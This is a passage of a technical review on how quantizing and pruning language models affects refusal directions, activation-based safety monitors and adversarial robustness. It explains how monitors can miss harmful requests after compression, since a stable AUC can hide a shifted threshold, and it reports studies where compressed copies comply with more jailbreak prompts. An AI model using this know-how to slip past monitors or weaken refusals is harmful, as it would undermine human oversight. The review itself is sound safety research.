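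Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 requests per class for the published cosine of 0.996, although Varshney says that n is unknown. With n = 128, the formula gives floors of 0.967 and 0.987. The published cosine is above both, so there is no sign of a rotation beyond sampling noise. A small rotation is still possible, because both models processed the same requests and so shared most of the sampling error. An unchanged direction would therefore have a cosine even closer to 1. The pruned copies' cosines of 0.34 to 0.90 are far below both floors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them.

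A high cosine can also arise for reasons unrelated to refusal. *To Reason but Not to Stop (2026)*, which studies pruned reasoning models, notes that copies pruned from the same dense model should have somewhat similar directions, whatever those directions represent. It therefore compares its cosines with several baselines.

#### A test at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney then simulated quantization of Qwen2.5-1.5B and estimated the refusal direction from the same 89 requests per class at each precision.

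| Precision | Cosine with dense direction | Cosine between halves within the quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| 4 bits | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

The last column is the noise floor. Varshney measured it within each quantized model because rounding errors vary from one request to the next, which could make the estimated direction noisier without rotating it. At 4 bits, the cosine between halves had a standard deviation of 0.0052 over 200 random splits. The test detects a rotation if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the average, which at 4 bits means below 0.9699. The 4-bit cosine is below that threshold but the 8-bit cosine isn't, so the test detected a rotation only at 4 bits, though it could have missed a small one at 8 bits.

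The evidence for a rotation at 4 bits is stronger than the narrow margin suggests, because with the shared requests, the cosine should be well above 0.98 if the direction had not rotated. The rotation is moderate. A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to 15 degrees, so the new direction is still close to the old one. Varshney also found that removing the direction still suppressed much of the refusal at every precision, but did not report exact rates because nobody had checked the automatic refusal labels against human ones.

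Two studies of directions other than refusal also found that 4-bit quantization changed them more than 8-bit quantization did. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed directions for sentiment and for the length of a model's reasoning in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine similarities between the quantized and 16-bit directions were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. They did not report noise floors, so some of the difference from 1 may be sampling error. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, studied vectors that push two small models away from toxic language. Four-bit quantization changed the average push by 11% to 13% of its length, and 8-bit quantization changed it far less. In one variant of the method, restarting the algorithm that groups the hidden states changed the push as much as 4-bit quantization did.

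### Why a stable score can hide a shifted threshold

Suppose a monitor assigns scores of 3, 5 and 7 to three harmful requests and −3, −1 and 1 to three harmless ones, and flags any request that scores above 2. It makes no mistakes. If quantization lowers every score by 4, the harmful requests score −1, 1 and 3, and the monitor catches only one of them.

This failure doesn't change the AUC, a common measure of such monitors. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is still 1 after the shift. When Varshney shifted all the states in an artificial data set along the monitor's direction, the AUC stayed at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%.

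The cosine between refusal directions has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the harmful and harmless averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1). If compression adds (−2, 0) to every state, they become (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Their difference is still (3, 0), so the cosine is exactly 1, even though harmful requests now sit closer to where the dense model puts harmless ones.

The refusal signal can also weaken without shifting. In Varshney's artificial data, shrinking it to 30% of its strength lowered the AUC to 0.670. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of that lost to weakening, so the two problems need different repairs. To tell them apart, Varshney recommends plotting the quantized model's scores against the dense model's for the same requests. A pure shift changes the intercept and keeps the slope at 1, while weakening lowers the slope.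 These simulations show what a measure can miss, but not how often real quantization causes either problem.

### Copies that keep the direction but refuse less

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The versions included copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, and copies in up to seven llama.cpp formats. Each version was given the same quality and safety tests, with plain harmful requests among the safety tests.

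In nine copies, the refusal rate dropped by 12 to 68 points while answer quality improved or fell by less than two points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. None were among the 22 llama.cpp copies in formats of about 4 bits or more, which fits Kaya's finding that the Q4_K_M format shifted neither of two models.

The most extreme cases may not be due to quantization alone. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B refused 62 and 68 points less often, but their answers also became over 8 points more similar to the reference answers. Rounding should rarely improve a model that much, so something else, such as the prompt format, may have differed between the versions. The results also depend on how the replies are labeled. When an AI judge classified them, the largest changes in refusal were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. All nine copies stayed in the group under a second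 judge's labels.

Kadadekar then checked whether internal measurements could identify the dangerous copies among 17 dense, AWQ and GPTQ versions. The cosine similarity with the dense model's refusal direction was above 0.97 in every quantized copy and did not separate the dangerous copies from the others (p = 0.61). The entropy of the first reply token, which measures how undecided the model is, did not separate them either. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of quantized copies in general, not just the dangerous ones.

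With so few copies, the tests could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the high cosines undermine Chhabra and Khalili's explanation for the safety of quantized models. If copies can keep the refusal direction but lose a large share of their refusals, keeping the direction is not enough to keep the behavior. Kadadekar found that changes in the wording of refusals were a better predictor. A score based on four measures of this change flagged all nine copies and one borderline case, although Kadadekar had tuned it on the same data.

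### Recognizing danger before the first word

The refusal direction combines recognizing harm with deciding to refuse. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recognition separately. They used a method that estimates which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to say later. For each prompt, they applied this method to the hidden state just before the reply, listed the top 100 words at every layer, and counted those related to safety, such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

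They compared 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words, so a model could not separate them by vocabulary alone. Their main score is the AUC of the safety-word count. They also computed an AUC for words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step". A rise in this second AUC means these words become more common on harmful requests relative to harmless ones.

The table shows the change from 16 bits to 4 bits for the three standard Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 2. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply.

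| Model | Change in safety AUC | Change in compliance AUC | Harmful replies, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.041 | +0.047 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.004 | +0.048 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.006 | +0.038 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.000 | +0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% |

At 8 bits, the safety AUC changed by at most 0.011 in all six models tested. At 4 bits, recognition weakened noticeably only in the smallest model. The compliance score changed more, which Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret as the main vulnerability of quantized models, but none of these four models gave more harmful replies. The compliance words may also be a poor sign of willingness to comply. In the 16-bit Gemma, they were more common on harmful requests than on harmless ones, even though the model refused 96% of the harmful requests. This is probably because polite refusals often offer other help.

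In Qwen3-8B, harmful requests produced 9.7 times as many safety words as harmless ones at 16 bits, and 8.5 times as many at 4 bits. This change barely affected the AUC, a ranking score, which fell by only 0.006 because almost every harmful request still ranked above almost every harmless one.

The study also included a version of Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed. Its safety AUC was only 0.593 at 16 bits but rose by 0.086 at 4 bits, and harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. If so, quantization can slightly restore a safeguard as well as damage it.

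### Monitors trained on the dense model

Some developers detect harmful requests with a monitor, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes of a model's hidden states. A monitor trained on the dense model may not work on a quantized copy. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and left the monitors unchanged. The four kinds of monitor were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Each kind was trained at six layers, five times per layer.

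| Update | Combinations tested | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small added set of weights | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same on a 4-bit model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The median change after quantization was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the method. The 840 combinations come from only two models and overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 840 independent tests. The contrast with fine-tuning is still large and appeared in both models. Monitors retrained on the fine-tuned models recovered nearly all of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning mostly moved the information instead of deleting it.

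These results fit the small rotations that Varshney and others measured. A boundary that separated the dense model's states well usually still separates the quantized model's states. But the AUC doesn't measure whether the old threshold still works. Duan also measured how many harmful cases the monitors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, but those figures combine the effects of quantization and fine-tuning.

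### What happens on attacked requests?

Even without compression, a signal that works on plain requests may fail on adversarial ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards? (2026)* tested a hidden-state monitor that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that attackers had adapted to the defenses. Studies of compressed models therefore need to be sorted by whether they used plain or adversarial prompts.

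| Study | Prompts for the internal measurement | Prompts for the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and Khalili | Plain | Plain and attacked, pruned copies only |
| Varshney | Plain | Plain, rates withheld |
| Kadadekar | Plain | Mostly plain, with some jailbreak prompts |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Plain | Plain |
| Duan | Labeled examples, with no attack on the tested model | None |
| Kaya | Attacked | Attacked |

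Only Kaya measured the refusal signal on the attacked prompts, by projecting each internal state onto the dense model's refusal direction. This projection captures a shift along that direction, which a cosine between directions does not. If the shift controlled behavior, compressed copies with a lower projection should comply more often.

Qwen2.5-3B partly fits this prediction. With the reply already begun, 4-bit rounding lowered the projection by 0.80 and increased harmful replies. Applying half the rounding error lowered the projection by 0.36, and applying twice the error lowered it by 2.16. But the projection also fell in two copies that did not become more compliant, by 0.66 in one with random noise and by 0.61 in one in another 4-bit format. Across 15 altered copies, the rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 (p = 0.10).

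Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, and its projection rose slightly, by 0.13. The correlation across 14 copies was −0.54 (p = 0.047). The copy with twice the rounding error complied least often, but its projection fell by 0.33, although it was predicted to rise.

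## How can a small internal change alter the output so much?

Some 4-bit copies keep nearly the same refusal direction as the dense model but refuse far fewer requests. Several mechanisms could turn a small internal change into a large change in behavior. The model's choice of each next word depends on small differences between its scores for the candidates, and every word it writes becomes part of its next input. Some layers also amplify changes much more in a few directions than in others. Proofs or measurements support each mechanism, but the measurements come from ordinary text or from images. No published study appears to have shown that any of these mechanisms makes a compressed language model fail on adversarial text.

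### From scores to probabilities

A language model's scores for the tokens in its vocabulary are its logits, z. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where the temperature T controls how random the choice of words is. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

He and colleagues derived approximations for the effect of a small change Δz in the logits. The loss in cosine similarity is

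1 − cos(z, z + Δz) ≈ ‖Δz⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²),

where Δz⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to z. The same formula applies to hidden states. For the probabilities, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a new distribution q is from an old one p. Each token's new probability is its old probability times e^(Δz_i/T), divided by the average of that factor over all tokens. This gives

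KL(p‖q) = log(average of e^(Δz/T)) − average of Δz/T.

For small changes, the averages of Δz/T cancel and half the variance remains:

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²).

The averages and the variance weight each token by its probability in the dense model.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, both with a logit of 20, and compression changes the logits by 0.2 and −0.2. The cosine loss is only 0.08 / (2 × 800) = 0.00005, but the probabilities go from 50/50 to about 60/40. The table compares this case with three others at T = 1.

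| Dense logits | Change | Cosine loss | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.00005 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.02 |
| (2, 2) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.005 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.02 |
| (20, 10) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.00007 | 99.995% / 0.005% | 99.997% / 0.003% | 0.000004 |
| (20, 20) | (5, 5) | 0 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 |

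He and colleagues conclude that softmax amplifies the effect of pruning. The first two rows suggest that part of the amplification comes from the choice of measure. The probabilities change equally in both rows, but the cosine loss is 100 times smaller in the row where the logits share a large common value. Softmax ignores that value, but cosine doesn't. Subtracting the average logit before computing the cosine would show how much amplification remains.

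The third row shows that the same change has almost no effect when the model is confident. With two tokens, the variance is p(1 − p)d², where d is the change in the difference between their logits. For a given d, this is largest at 50/50. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes leave texts near 50/50, so compression could change more answers on attacked texts than on clean ones, even if the compressed model's hidden states were equally close to the dense model's on both. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

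He et al. tested the approximations on Qwen-2.5-7B by pruning one layer at a time and multiplying that layer's output by the model's final matrix to get logits. In most layers, the hidden states and logits stayed very similar to the dense model's, but the probabilities fluctuated widely. The cosine formula matched the measurements well except in the first and last layers, where the changes were too large for the approximation to hold. The mismatch in the last layer matters because the model's actual logits come from that layer.

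Tests that prune one layer at a time also usually understate how far the whole pruned model drifts, because the cosine loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose pruning each of eight layers alone would cause a loss of 0.001, and later layers pass the errors on unchanged. The combined loss would be about 0.008 if the errors were unrelated and 0.064 if they all pointed the same way. The final state can therefore differ noticeably even when each layer's own similarity is high. CKA could also miss this difference because it depends mostly on high-variance directions.

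Quantization changed the model less than pruning did. A copy quantized with AWQ stayed closer to the original in hidden states, logits and probabilities than copies of the same model with half their weights or eight attention layers removed.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

As described earlier, Mistral-7B without eight attention layers could still choose answers, but the answers it wrote were much worse. The table also shows He and colleagues' results for removing eight MLP layers and for two of the written tests.

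| Test | Dense | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers, average of five tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School mathematics (one of the written tests) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Short programs (one of the written tests) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In a multiple-choice test, the model reads the question once and compares a few options. Pruning can change the probabilities of thousands of other tokens without affecting the result, as long as the same option still ranks first. When the model writes an answer, it chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, and each choice affects the next. If a pruned model picked the same token as the dense model 99% of the time, it would have about a 37% chance of writing 100 identical tokens. An answer can be worded differently and still be correct, but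 a wrong number early in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

The hidden states were less stable than the multiple-choice scores suggest. He et al. also removed eight attention layers from a version of Mistral built for document search, which compares the final hidden states of a query and a document directly. Its average score fell from 58.9 to 53.4, even though the task involves neither softmax nor generating text.

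Pruned classifiers choose a label in a single step, so errors that accumulate during text generation can't explain why they fail under word substitution. Such errors are a more plausible explanation for chat models, where a small change at the start of a reply could decide whether the model refuses. However, Kadadekar found that a model's uncertainty about its first token did not distinguish the quantized copies that had stopped refusing from the others. Near-ties between possible first tokens therefore don't seem to be the main cause of those failures.

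### Directions that a layer amplifies

A layer can also magnify a small change in its input. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions in each layer hold most of its weight. They argue that this concentration gives an attacker a few very sensitive directions to exploit.

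Two small matrices show the idea:

A = [5, 0; 0, 5] and B = [7, 0; 0, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows. Their squared entries both add up to 50. Suppose an attacker can change the input by a vector of length 0.1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Output change if the input moves along the first coordinate | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Output change if it moves along the second coordinate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Typical (root-mean-square) change for a random direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
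| Share of the squared weights lost by deleting the second row | 50% | 2% |

B is much easier to compress than A and responds just as strongly to random changes. But an attacker who finds B's first coordinate gets a 40% larger effect.

#### The bound

The singular values of a matrix are its gains along separate directions, 5 and 5 for A and 7 and 1 for B. Suppose we keep the k largest of them. Let ε be the share of their total that we lose, and let β be how far the k-th value falls below the largest, as a fraction of the largest. For a layer of width h, Barsbey and colleagues proved that

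largest gain ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × √h/k × ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, √50 in the example. With k = 1, ε is 0.5 for A and 0.125 for B, so the limits are 5 and 8.75. The true largest gains are 5 and 7.

An upper limit can't show that a gain is actually high, so the paper also gives a lower one:

√((1 − hε²)/k) × ‖W‖ ≤ largest gain.

This gives 5 for A and 6.96 for B. So for a single layer of fixed overall size, strong concentration in one direction forces a high gain.

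In a network with several layers, the result also depends on how the sensitive directions line up. Two layers like B in a row have a combined gain of 49 in the first coordinate, compared with 25 for two layers like A. But if the second layer is [1, 0; 0, 7], the combined gain is only 7 in every direction. The bound for a whole network therefore multiplies the layers' limits by correction factors for alignment. Calling the result L, Barsbey and colleagues obtain

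average loss under attack ≤ ordinary average loss + δ × L × ‖C‖,

where δ is the maximum length of the attacker's change to the input and C holds the weights of the final classifier.

The proof covers fully connected networks that set negative values to zero between layers and sort inputs into two classes. It assumes that the attacker can add any sufficiently small vector to the input. For whole networks, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not rule out a compressible network being robust.

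#### The experiments

Barsbey and colleagues checked the bound on a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into two groups. The bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss under attack, but the two were closely correlated (0.947). They also examined 100 attacked images in another small network, trained on photographs. Attacks on the ordinary version used all 20 leading directions, while those on a highly compressible version concentrated on a few. An attack that only queried the model found the same directions as one with full access, though it took about 200 steps instead of six.

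They then trained larger networks with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. The table shows the results for two image transformers, ViT and Swin.

| Strength of the penalty | ViT, clean accuracy | ViT, accuracy under attack | Swin, clean accuracy | Swin, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
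| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin is the clearer case because its clean accuracy hardly changed while its accuracy under attack fell by more than three-quarters. The pattern also appeared in several convolutional image networks and in CLIP, which matches images with captions. However, very mild penalties slightly increased robustness in some networks. Greater compressibility also made networks more vulnerable to single perturbations that each work on many images.

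The results don't extend to all kinds of compression. A penalty that pushes individual weights toward zero, regardless of which neuron they belong to, partly offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons. Wanda also removes scattered weights, so the theory gives little reason to expect the same harm from it. Barsbey and colleagues left quantization to future work.

#### A shared weakness does not create a gap

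These experiments compare networks trained to be more or less compressible, not a dense model and its compressed copy. Zeroing the second row of B gives a compressed copy, [7, 0; 0, 0], whose largest gain is still 7. An attack along the first coordinate moves the outputs of both matrices by 0.7, so the copy is as vulnerable to it as the original, and the gap between their outputs doesn't widen.

What widens the gap is the compression error. If compression changes a layer's weights from W to W + E, and an attack changes the layer's input from v to v′, the two outputs shift by different amounts, and the mismatch is

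(W + E)(v′ − v) − W(v′ − v) = E(v′ − v).

In the example, E is [0, 0; 0, −1], so only movement along the second coordinate separates the two models. The direction that most damages the dense model can therefore be completely different from the one that most damages the agreement between the models. In a deeper network, the formula applies only within one layer, because the two models' inputs to that layer already differ.

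### Do sensitive directions matter for text?

Some of the theory's assumptions fail for language models. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running sum. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) notes that the upper limit on such a network's sensitivity is a product over its layers, so it grows with depth. If each of 32 layers could make a change 50% larger, the limit would be 1.5³², or about 430,000, which is too high to rule out almost anything, whether or not the model is compressed.

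A text attacker also can't add an arbitrary small vector. Replacing a word with another changes its starting vector by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and the available near-synonyms may not move the text in a direction the model is sensitive to. An attacker who can append any text to a request has more freedom, so the mechanism may be more relevant to attacks on chat models than to word substitution, but this is speculation.

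In the closest test in language models, by contrast, compression generally increased robustness. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing large weight matrices with products of two smaller ones, which reduces the number of directions each matrix uses. They then tested the models on an existing set of adversarial texts for three classification tasks.

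This doesn't refute Barsbey and colleagues, because removing weak directions from a finished model doesn't have to raise its largest gain. The increase in robustness is also uncertain. Asante and colleagues measured robustness by the drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial text, and a model reduced to guessing would show no drop. They used the same adversarial texts for every model, so the test doesn't show how well the compressed models would withstand attacks aimed at them.

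Fang and colleagues suggest that quantization might help because coarser weights make a model rely on essential features, and because the steps between the permitted values act as thresholds that shield the model from small changes. The second idea doesn't fit models that round only their weights, because their outputs still vary smoothly with the input vectors. Fang and colleagues did not test the first idea directly.

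### Inputs on which the compression error is large

Compression methods keep the error E small on the calibration text, but it can still be large on other inputs. Suppose a unit has weights 0.4 and 1, and quantization allows only 0 or 1 for each. On the calibration input (1, 0.5), the correct output is 0.9.

| Quantized weights | Output on (1, 0.5), correct value 0.9 | Output on (0, 1), correct value 1 |
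|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

A method that minimizes the calibration error picks the first row, which is completely wrong on the new input. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves that this can happen even when both candidates have arbitrarily small calibration errors. An attacker could in principle search for such inputs, but the proof doesn't show that they are common in real models or that readable text can produce them.

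In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured which passages of ordinary text quantization harms most. They ran 10,000 passages from web pages through four models with 7 to 70 billion weights and through 3-bit and 4-bit copies of those models. Their measure of error was the increase in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model predicts a passage worse. Different quantization methods tended to fail on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.82 between errors across 50 pairs of quantized copies. The cause must therefore lie largely in how the dense model processes those passages.

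#### Small states, large errors

The passages with the largest errors had unusually small hidden states in the dense model's later layers. At the last layer, the correlation between hidden-state size and 3-bit error averaged −0.66 to −0.80, depending on the model. This is surprising because larger inputs normally magnify errors in the weights.

Chang and colleagues trace the pattern to a step called RMSNorm, which rescales the hidden state before each MLP. It divides the state by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. In the later layers, these factors are often very small for the coordinate with the most extreme values. Suppose the factors are 0.1 and 1:

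| Hidden state | Length before RMSNorm | State after RMSNorm | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 10.05 | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.20 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | (0.13, 0.63) | 0.65 |

The state that was shorter is now longer. If rounding has changed the weight on the second coordinate by 0.02, the output error is 0.003 for the first state and 0.013 for the second. Over many layers, such differences could add up to a large error in the final prediction.

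#### Errors that build up over layers

To find where the damage arises, Chang and colleagues took the 10% of passages with the largest errors and replaced some of the 3-bit model's internal values in the upper half of its layers with the dense model's. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The gate is the part of the MLP that controls how much of each signal passes through.

| Values taken from the dense model | Perplexity |
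|---|---|
| None | 10.68 |
| Attention outputs | 9.27 |
| MLP gate outputs | 6.42 |
| Complete MLP outputs | 5.95 |
| All (the dense model itself) | 5.62 |

Correcting the gates' outputs removed most of the damage. In a copy quantized with another 3-bit method, giving the gates the dense model's inputs lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, while restoring the gates' own weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45. Most of the damage therefore comes from errors that the hidden states picked up in earlier layers, which is also why keeping the last seven layers of a 12-billion-weight Mistral model at 16 bits helped little.

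The affected passages also depended more on the dense model's last few layers. When Chang and colleagues converted the model's intermediate states into predictions, the predictions for these passages stayed poor until those layers and then improved sharply. Small errors in the states can disrupt that late correction.

#### What this suggests about attacked text

If an attack shrinks the dense model's late hidden states, quantization errors should grow on the attacked input. Researchers could check for shrinkage using the dense model alone, but they would need a quantized copy to confirm that the errors grow. Different quantization methods fail on the same web pages. If they also fail on the same attacked texts, an input that makes one quantized copy diverge from the original may do the same to others.

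Strange-looking text does not by itself cause large errors. One 3-bit method raised the negative log-likelihood by an average of only 0.14 on passages that the dense Llama-3-70B predicted very badly, compared with 0.67 on those it predicted best. Quantization might therefore affect an attack that adds random-looking characters less than it affects fluent text. But these figures measure how well a model predicts the passage it is reading, while the success of an attack on a chat model depends on the model's reply.

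## Does divergence from the dense model mean less robustness?

Divergence from the dense model can be a sign of lost robustness, but only if the dense model was robust. If the dense model is easy to fool, a compressed model that matches it closely will be too, and diverging from it may make a compressed model harder to fool.

The usual argument is that compression makes the hidden states differ from the dense model's, so they no longer support whatever helped the dense model resist attacks, and more attacks succeed. If so, compressed copies that diverge more should be less robust. A similarity score should also predict a copy's robustness before anyone attacks it, and making a copy more similar to the dense model should make it more robust.

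A small example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a classifier's hidden state has two numbers, and it gives the correct label whenever their sum is positive. An attacker can't change the first number but can lower the second by up to 2.5. One compressed copy keeps only the first number, and another keeps only the second.

| Model | State on clean text | State under attack | Sum under attack | Clean gap | Adversarial gap |
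|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | (1, 1) | (1, −1.5) | −0.5 (wrong) | – | – |
| Copy without the second number | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Copy without the first number | (0, 1) | (0, −1.5) | −1.5 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |

On clean text, the compressed copies' internal representations are equally far from the dense model's. Under attack, this distance grows only for the robust copy, because the attack changes the dense model's representations but not the robust copy's.

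Now suppose the attacker can lower the second number by only 1.5. The dense state becomes (1, −0.5), and the dense model still gives the correct label. The copy without the first number fails, with a gap of 1, while the copy without the second succeeds, with a gap of 0.5. So the robust copy has the larger gap only when the attack fools the dense model.

In compressed language models, divergence from the dense model is only loosely related to fragility. In Kadadekar, similarity to the dense refusal direction did not distinguish the quantized copies that had stopped refusing from the others. Kaya found only a moderate correlation between compliance and movement away from refusal.

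### A close copy shares the dense model's weaknesses

The clearest evidence that compressed copies inherit the dense model's weaknesses comes from image networks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* altered images to fool four dense networks, then tested the same images on copies with 10% to 50% of their filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern) removed. Under a standard gradient attack, the dense VGG19 classified 7.7% of the images correctly, and its copies 7.3% to 8.3%. The dense ResNet50 classified 7.8% correctly, and its copies 7.1% to 8.3%.

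Two other networks, pruned with a different rule for choosing filters, were exceptions. Their pruned copies scored about 18% with 10% of the filters removed, compared with about 7% for the dense originals. With 20% removed, the copies scored 7% or less, so the improvement may not reflect a general effect of pruning.

The paper concludes that compression does not undermine robustness. But the dense networks it tested had almost no robustness to begin with, since guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. The result shows that the pruned copies kept the originals' weaknesses, but we can't infer from it whether pruning would preserve robustness in a network that had it.

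In language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from a pruned copy to the full model. The goal was to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, which requires many attacks. The method removes 25% of the neurons in a classifier's MLPs, computes harmful changes to the hidden states on this smaller copy, and applies the changes to the full model. The changes still worked well enough to train the full model to resist attacks, though with a moderate loss of robustness.

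How well the attacks worked on the full model depended on which neurons the pruned copy kept. The pruning method scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the error with respect to that activation, ignoring the sign, and summing over tokens and texts. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.4, so it ranks below one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. Naive pruning made the attacks much less effective on the full model. The shared weakness therefore comes partly from how the neurons were chosen, and a copy pruned by other rules may share less of it. The attacks also changed hidden states directly, which an attacker who can only edit text cannot do.

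An attacker often has the published dense model but not the compressed copy in use. In that case, similarity to a vulnerable dense model is a disadvantage. Many of the prompts that Belkhiter and colleagues made for the dense Vicuna also worked on its quantized copy. Barsbey and colleagues' account of sensitive directions also implies this disadvantage, since a compressed layer can keep the direction in which the original was most sensitive.

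### Robust image networks differ from ordinary ones

Image networks trained to resist attacks can differ greatly from ordinary ones in their internal representations, which suggests that similarity to an ordinary network doesn't by itself protect a copy. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare the hidden layers of networks with the same architecture, trained with and without adversarial training, and found very low similarity even on unaltered images. The ordinary network classified 94.9% of clean images correctly and none under attack, while the adversarially trained network classified 87.6% of clean images correctly and 44.2% under attack.

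An attack also changed the robust network's states much less than the ordinary network's. In the robust network, CKA between states on clean and attacked images stayed high until roughly the last ten layers, while in the ordinary network it fell to almost zero by the last layer.

The study also measured how well attacks transfer between networks of different widths. The table shows accuracy on images altered to fool the widest network of each type, so low accuracy means the attack transferred well.

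| Attack made on | Accuracy of other ordinary networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Widest ordinary network | 4–15% | 82–88% |
| Widest adversarially trained network | 73–79% (all ordinary networks) | 63–64% (other widths) |

Attacks on one ordinary network almost always fooled another, but attacks on the adversarially trained network left ordinary networks fairly accurate. Cianfarani and colleagues attribute this to the difference in representations, since CKA between the two types of network dropped right after the first layer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the representations. It isn't needed for the high accuracies at the top right, because those networks resist most attacks anyway.

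Robust networks don't all learn the same representation either. Klabunde and colleagues compared image networks at several levels of robustness, using CKA, Procrustes and two other measures. On ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs, more robust networks had more similar hidden states under all four measures. On two smaller data sets, only a measure of shared nearest neighbors showed a significant trend. Even on ImageNet, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness increased. Retraining only the final classification layer made the predictions more alike, which means that much of the disagreement arose after the hidden states being compared. A compressed copy could therefore be robust without matching a robust dense model's hidden states, and matching them wouldn't guarantee the same predictions.

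One of their methods also shows that an exact copy of an ordinary network's hidden states would inherit its failure to distinguish some visibly different pictures. They altered a photograph from one class until the network's hidden state nearly matched its hidden state for a photograph from another class. For ordinary networks, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the original, but for robust networks, it contained visible parts of the other photograph, such as a fish's fins.

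### Does a similarity score predict which attacks will work?

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tried to predict attack success from CKA for many pairs of image networks. A decision tree, which splits the data by a series of thresholds, predicted the success of several kinds of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. More complex networks had lower similarity scores but were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks, which doesn't fit a simple rule that less similar networks are safer from each other's attacks.

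The prediction would be hard to apply to compressed copies. The CKA scores between these networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.993 after plain 4-bit quantization. A decision tree treats all values above its highest threshold alike, so it would not distinguish a copy at 0.99 from one at 0.80.

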